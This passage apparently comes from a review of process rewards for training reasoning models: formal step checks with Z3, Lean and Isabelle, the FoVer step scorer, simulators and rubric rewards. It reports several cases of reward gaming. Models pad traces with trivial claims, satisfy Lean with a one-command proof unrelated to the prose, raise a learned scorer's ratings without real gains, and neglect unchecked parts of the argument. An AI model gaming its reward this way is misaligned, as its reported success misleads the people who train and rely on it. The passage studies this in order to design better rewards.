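All three rules reward padding with trivial claims such as 2 + 2 = 4, though the share rule does so least. The penalty rule also rewards the model for leaving out an undecided step, even though the step may be correct and the whole argument may depend on it. Even the best models in Xie and colleagues' test failed to prove about 12% of true textbook steps, so the penalty rule would regularly punish correct steps. The share rule avoids this problem but rewards vagueness.

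*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a reward close to the share rule. It excludes steps with no applicable check from the normalization and scores failed checks as zero. A cap can also limit padding. In the training of Chem-R-Faithful, the bonus stops growing at five confirmed functional groups.

Chen, Zhou and Zhang use a stricter rule. A trace earns 1.0 if the answer is correct and the prover verifies every step, 0.3 if the answer is correct but some step fails, 0.1 if only the format is right, and otherwise nothing. The five-step trace would earn 0.3 if its answer were correct. Trivial steps earn nothing extra, but an undecided step lowers the reward as much as a false one. Penalizing undecided steps does little harm in simple logic puzzles, where a prover can decide nearly every step, but it would be a serious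 problem in research mathematics.

### Rewarding steps that a solver accepts

The model in Chen, Zhou and Zhang's system writes each step in prose and adds a short record of the conclusion in formal logic, the rule it used, and the earlier steps it relied on. A prover tests whether the conclusion follows from those steps. The puzzles come with formal versions of their premises, so the model doesn't have to translate the question.

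The researchers trained the model on 769 puzzles and compared this method with two others, one that based the reward only on the answer and one that had the model write complete Lean proofs. The table gives percentages of all traces. "Sound" means that the answer was correct and a model judge found the reasoning valid.

| Training method | Correct, hard puzzles | Sound, hard puzzles | Correct, extra puzzles | Sound, extra puzzles |
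|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3 | 33.1 | 83.2 | 10.5 |
| Formal record for each step | 93.0 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 56.1 |

The extra puzzles were a new and harder set. The large rise in soundness is good evidence that step rewards can improve a trace, because a separate model judged soundness, not the prover that gave the reward. However, the training method changed both the reward and the format, and the judge may find structured steps easier to follow. Chen, Zhou and Zhang note that a fully verified trace can still be unsound, because the formal records may not cover everything in the prose.

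In the Lean version, few proofs compiled, and those that did were typically a single command that had Lean search for the proof. A model can satisfy the checker this way without explaining its reasoning, because such a proof can be valid yet almost unrelated to the prose beside it.

*Logic-Verified GRPO* gives partial credit instead. The solver Z3 checks each step separately, and the reward grows with the steps' formal validity. The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model and two sets of logic questions, FOLIO and ProntoQA. Training raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points with or without the step rewards, which made little difference overall.

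Step rewards seem to have helped with questions whose correct answer is "unknown" because the premises neither prove nor disprove the claim. The model got 41.7% of these right before training, 38.9% after training on answers alone and 55.6% with step rewards. A possible reason is that a model has to invent a step to reach a true-or-false conclusion, and Z3 rejects invented steps. But the percentages fit a test of just 36 such questions, with 15, 14 and 20 correct answers. If the test was that small, step rewards led to only six more correct answers than training on answers alone.

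In *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model has to argue for all three possible answers before choosing one. It writes a Lean proof that the statement is true, another that it is false, and a prose explanation of why the premises might not settle the question. Each part gets its own reward, so a failed proof that the statement is false doesn't count against a good proof that it is true. The prose explanation gets no reward from Lean, because the model doesn't have to prove that the answer is unknown.

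Across six logic benchmarks, this method beat the strongest alternative by an average of 6.39 points with Qwen3-4B, 5.00 with Llama-3.1-8B and 1.83 with Qwen3-8B. Training does not account for all of this gain, because the system can also use Lean's error messages to repair a failed proof up to three times during testing.

### FoVer, a step scorer trained on formal labels

Developers can also use verdicts to train a separate model that scores steps, then apply that model to text that no solver can read. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, FoVer. Two language models wrote formal solutions to logic problems and school mathematics problems. Z3 labeled 20,000 of the logic steps, and the proof assistant Isabelle labeled 20,000 of the mathematics steps. Half of the steps in each group were wrong.

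In one example, the premises are that A implies B, that B implies C, and that A is true. The first step correctly derives B from A and "A implies B". The next step derives C from B and "A implies B". Although C is true, it doesn't follow from the two facts the step cites, so Z3 finds a counterexample and labels the step wrong. A method that checked only the solution's conclusion would miss this error.

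The labels also take little compute. Once a solution exists, FoVer labels its steps without further calls to a language model, whereas labeling a step by whether a model can still reach the right answer from it often takes eight continuations.

Kamoi and colleagues then tested whether the scorer works on ordinary prose by comparing two models before and after training on these labels. The first row of the table gives the chance, in percent, that the scorer ranks a random correct step above a random wrong one, so guessing would give 50. The other rows give the percentage of correct answers when the scorer picks one of seven attempts.

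| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting wrong steps in mathematics | 67.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 85.8 |
| Choosing answers: mathematics | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Choosing answers: logic in prose | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Choosing answers: whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Choosing answers: general knowledge | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
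| Choosing answers: schedules, shuffled objects and sorting | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |

The training clearly transfers to finding errors in informal mathematics, but it helps much less with choosing answers to informal problems, where gains were under two points. Llama improved considerably on two of the three tasks furthest from the training data, while Qwen hardly changed on those two. The general knowledge results moved in opposite directions, and with at most 250 questions, a two-point change is about five answers.

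The scorer also learned the strictness of formal proof. One solution rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step, which didn't affect the answer. The scorer gave this step 1.00 before training and 0.68 afterward.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, report weaker transfer with a different method. They start from a verified logical argument, put an error into one step and recompute the steps that follow, so they know where the first error is. Training on 20,000 of these examples raised a scorer's F1 on mathematics from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100, which is still low. They say their templates may not cover the variety of errors models make in open-ended reasoning.

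Even when trained on perfect labels, the scorer is still a language model and can make mistakes that Z3 would not. This matters if developers use its scores to train another model. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, 2026) reports that optimizing a model directly for a learned scorer's ratings raised those ratings, while scores from a separate verifier stayed flat.

### Formal checks while the model writes

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, train models to call a checker while reasoning. After writing a step in prose, the model writes code that expresses the step's logic. An interpreter runs the code and returns the result to the model, which then continues reasoning. MolLean provides similar feedback in chemistry without training.

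Cao and colleagues produced training examples by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 add formal code to another model's correct reasoning traces. A program ran the code and compared the output with Claude's prediction. They discarded examples with serious mismatches and had a model rewrite the prose where the differences were small. They trained their models to imitate these examples, then used GRPO.

The GRPO reward depends on the final answer, the format and the number of interpreter calls. It has no term for the checker's verdict on a step, although the paper describes the method as penalizing false intermediate steps. The checker can therefore affect the reward only by helping the model reach the right answer.

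The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks of logic, mathematics and science for the version with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Prose only | With formal checks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 36.3% | 49.8% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 37.0% | 51.9% |

Most of the gain is already present after imitation training, before any reward is used. The comparison with the prose-only versions also overstates the benefit of the formal checks, because the standard instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored 43.7%, well above both. SimpleTIR, a model that uses Python mainly for calculation, averaged 49.4%. It did much better on the AIME 2024 competition problems, scoring 41.0% against 20.8%. Part of the benefit may therefore come simply from access to an interpreter.

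An early version of the training examples required a verdict of "proved" or "disproved" after every step, which encouraged models to write steps that were easy to verify. They stopped doing sums directly and used a solver to confirm them instead, and their mathematical performance got considerably worse. Cao and colleagues made the checks optional, which restored much of that performance without hurting logic.

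### Moves in a game and steps in a synthesis

For some tasks, a program can work out the best next move. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses such programs to reward a model after every action. One example is Minesweeper, in which a player uncovers cells on a grid and tries to avoid hidden mines. A program can calculate from the visible numbers how likely each covered cell is to hide a mine. If a model makes 20 sound moves and then mistakenly uncovers a mine, a reward for winning penalizes all 21 moves, whereas this method penalizes only the mistake.

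The program compares the model's action with the best action or an equivalent one. It doesn't check the reasoning, so a model that picks a safe cell for a bad reason gets the full reward. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method works best where step verdicts are available and reliable. Many practical tasks lack such verdicts. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to individual actions, points out that nobody can tell whether a web search was a good idea until the results arrive.

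Retrosynthesis, the task of proposing ingredients for a given chemical product, has a similar problem. For aspirin, a chemist might decide to break the ester bond, identify the two resulting fragments, and choose salicylic acid and acetic anhydride to supply them. A toolkit can test whether the fragments match the broken bond. Many training methods instead compare only the final ingredients with those in one recorded reaction, so other ingredients that would also work get no credit.

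*ChemPRM* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) splits the task into intermediate states of this kind. It trains a model on annotated examples and rewards it for the states as well as the result. On USPTO-50k, a standard collection of reactions, the paper reports performance competitive with the best existing methods and emphasizes gains in interpretability and robustness. This suggests that the step rewards made the predictions easier to inspect but not much more accurate. If the states must match an annotation, the reward can penalize a valid alternative route, as Guo and colleagues' reference traces did.

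### Simulators that reward only the answer

Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, train models on simulated physics problems with a system called Sim2Reason. A program assembles random scenes from parts such as blocks, pulleys and springs, runs them in the simulator MuJoCo and turns the recorded motion into questions. A model earns a reward if its answer is within 5% of the simulated value, regardless of its reasoning steps.

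The main protection against bad reasoning is to exclude questions that a model could answer correctly while misunderstanding the scene. For example, if a block slides on a wedge that can itself move, a model could treat the two as one solid object and still get the right number for some questions. To find such questions, the program removes parts of each scene or joins them together, then runs the simulation again. It discards any question whose answer stays the same, which eliminated about 15% of the questions.

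On mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 5.7% before training, 7.1% after training without the filter and 13.2% after training with it. The test has only 77 problems, so the filter's advantage is about five problems. Still, the result suggests that choosing training questions on which shortcuts give wrong answers can partly replace checking the steps.

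The training also helped outside the simulator. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 19.8% to 25.2% on Olympiad problems and from 78.4% to 82.8% on 500 competition mathematics problems. On a physics problem about a rocket leaving a planet near a star, a situation the system's library of parts can't represent, the model failed all eight attempts before training and succeeded in four of eight afterward. Prabhudesai and colleagues give examples of better physical reasoning and fewer arithmetic errors, but they don't measure how often the steps behind correct answers are valid.

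### What happens to the part nobody checks

*Rubric as Reward* most directly tests whether training on verdicts harms the rest of a trace. It scores logical reasoning on five criteria. Programs check the answer, the format and, with Z3, the validity of each step. The other two criteria, good use of the premises and completeness of the argument, require judgment.

The best reward built from the machine-checked criteria raised accuracy by 6.6 points to 51.8% on 166 hard questions, a gain of about eleven questions. Training raised scores on the criteria that programs could check but lowered scores on the judged ones, which the paper calls an "optimization tax". Versions with nearly the same accuracy also differed considerably in the quality of their reasoning, which testing only the answers would not have shown.

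This seems to conflict with Chen, Zhou and Zhang's result, where a judge found the whole trace much sounder after training. Their reward design may explain the difference. A trace earns the full reward only if it links every step to its premises and ends with the statement in question, so leaving out part of the argument lowers the reward. A reward for the validity of separate steps doesn't penalize such omissions. Chem-R-Faithful's training also didn't require the claims to lead to the answer, and its claims became more accurate but influenced the answer less.
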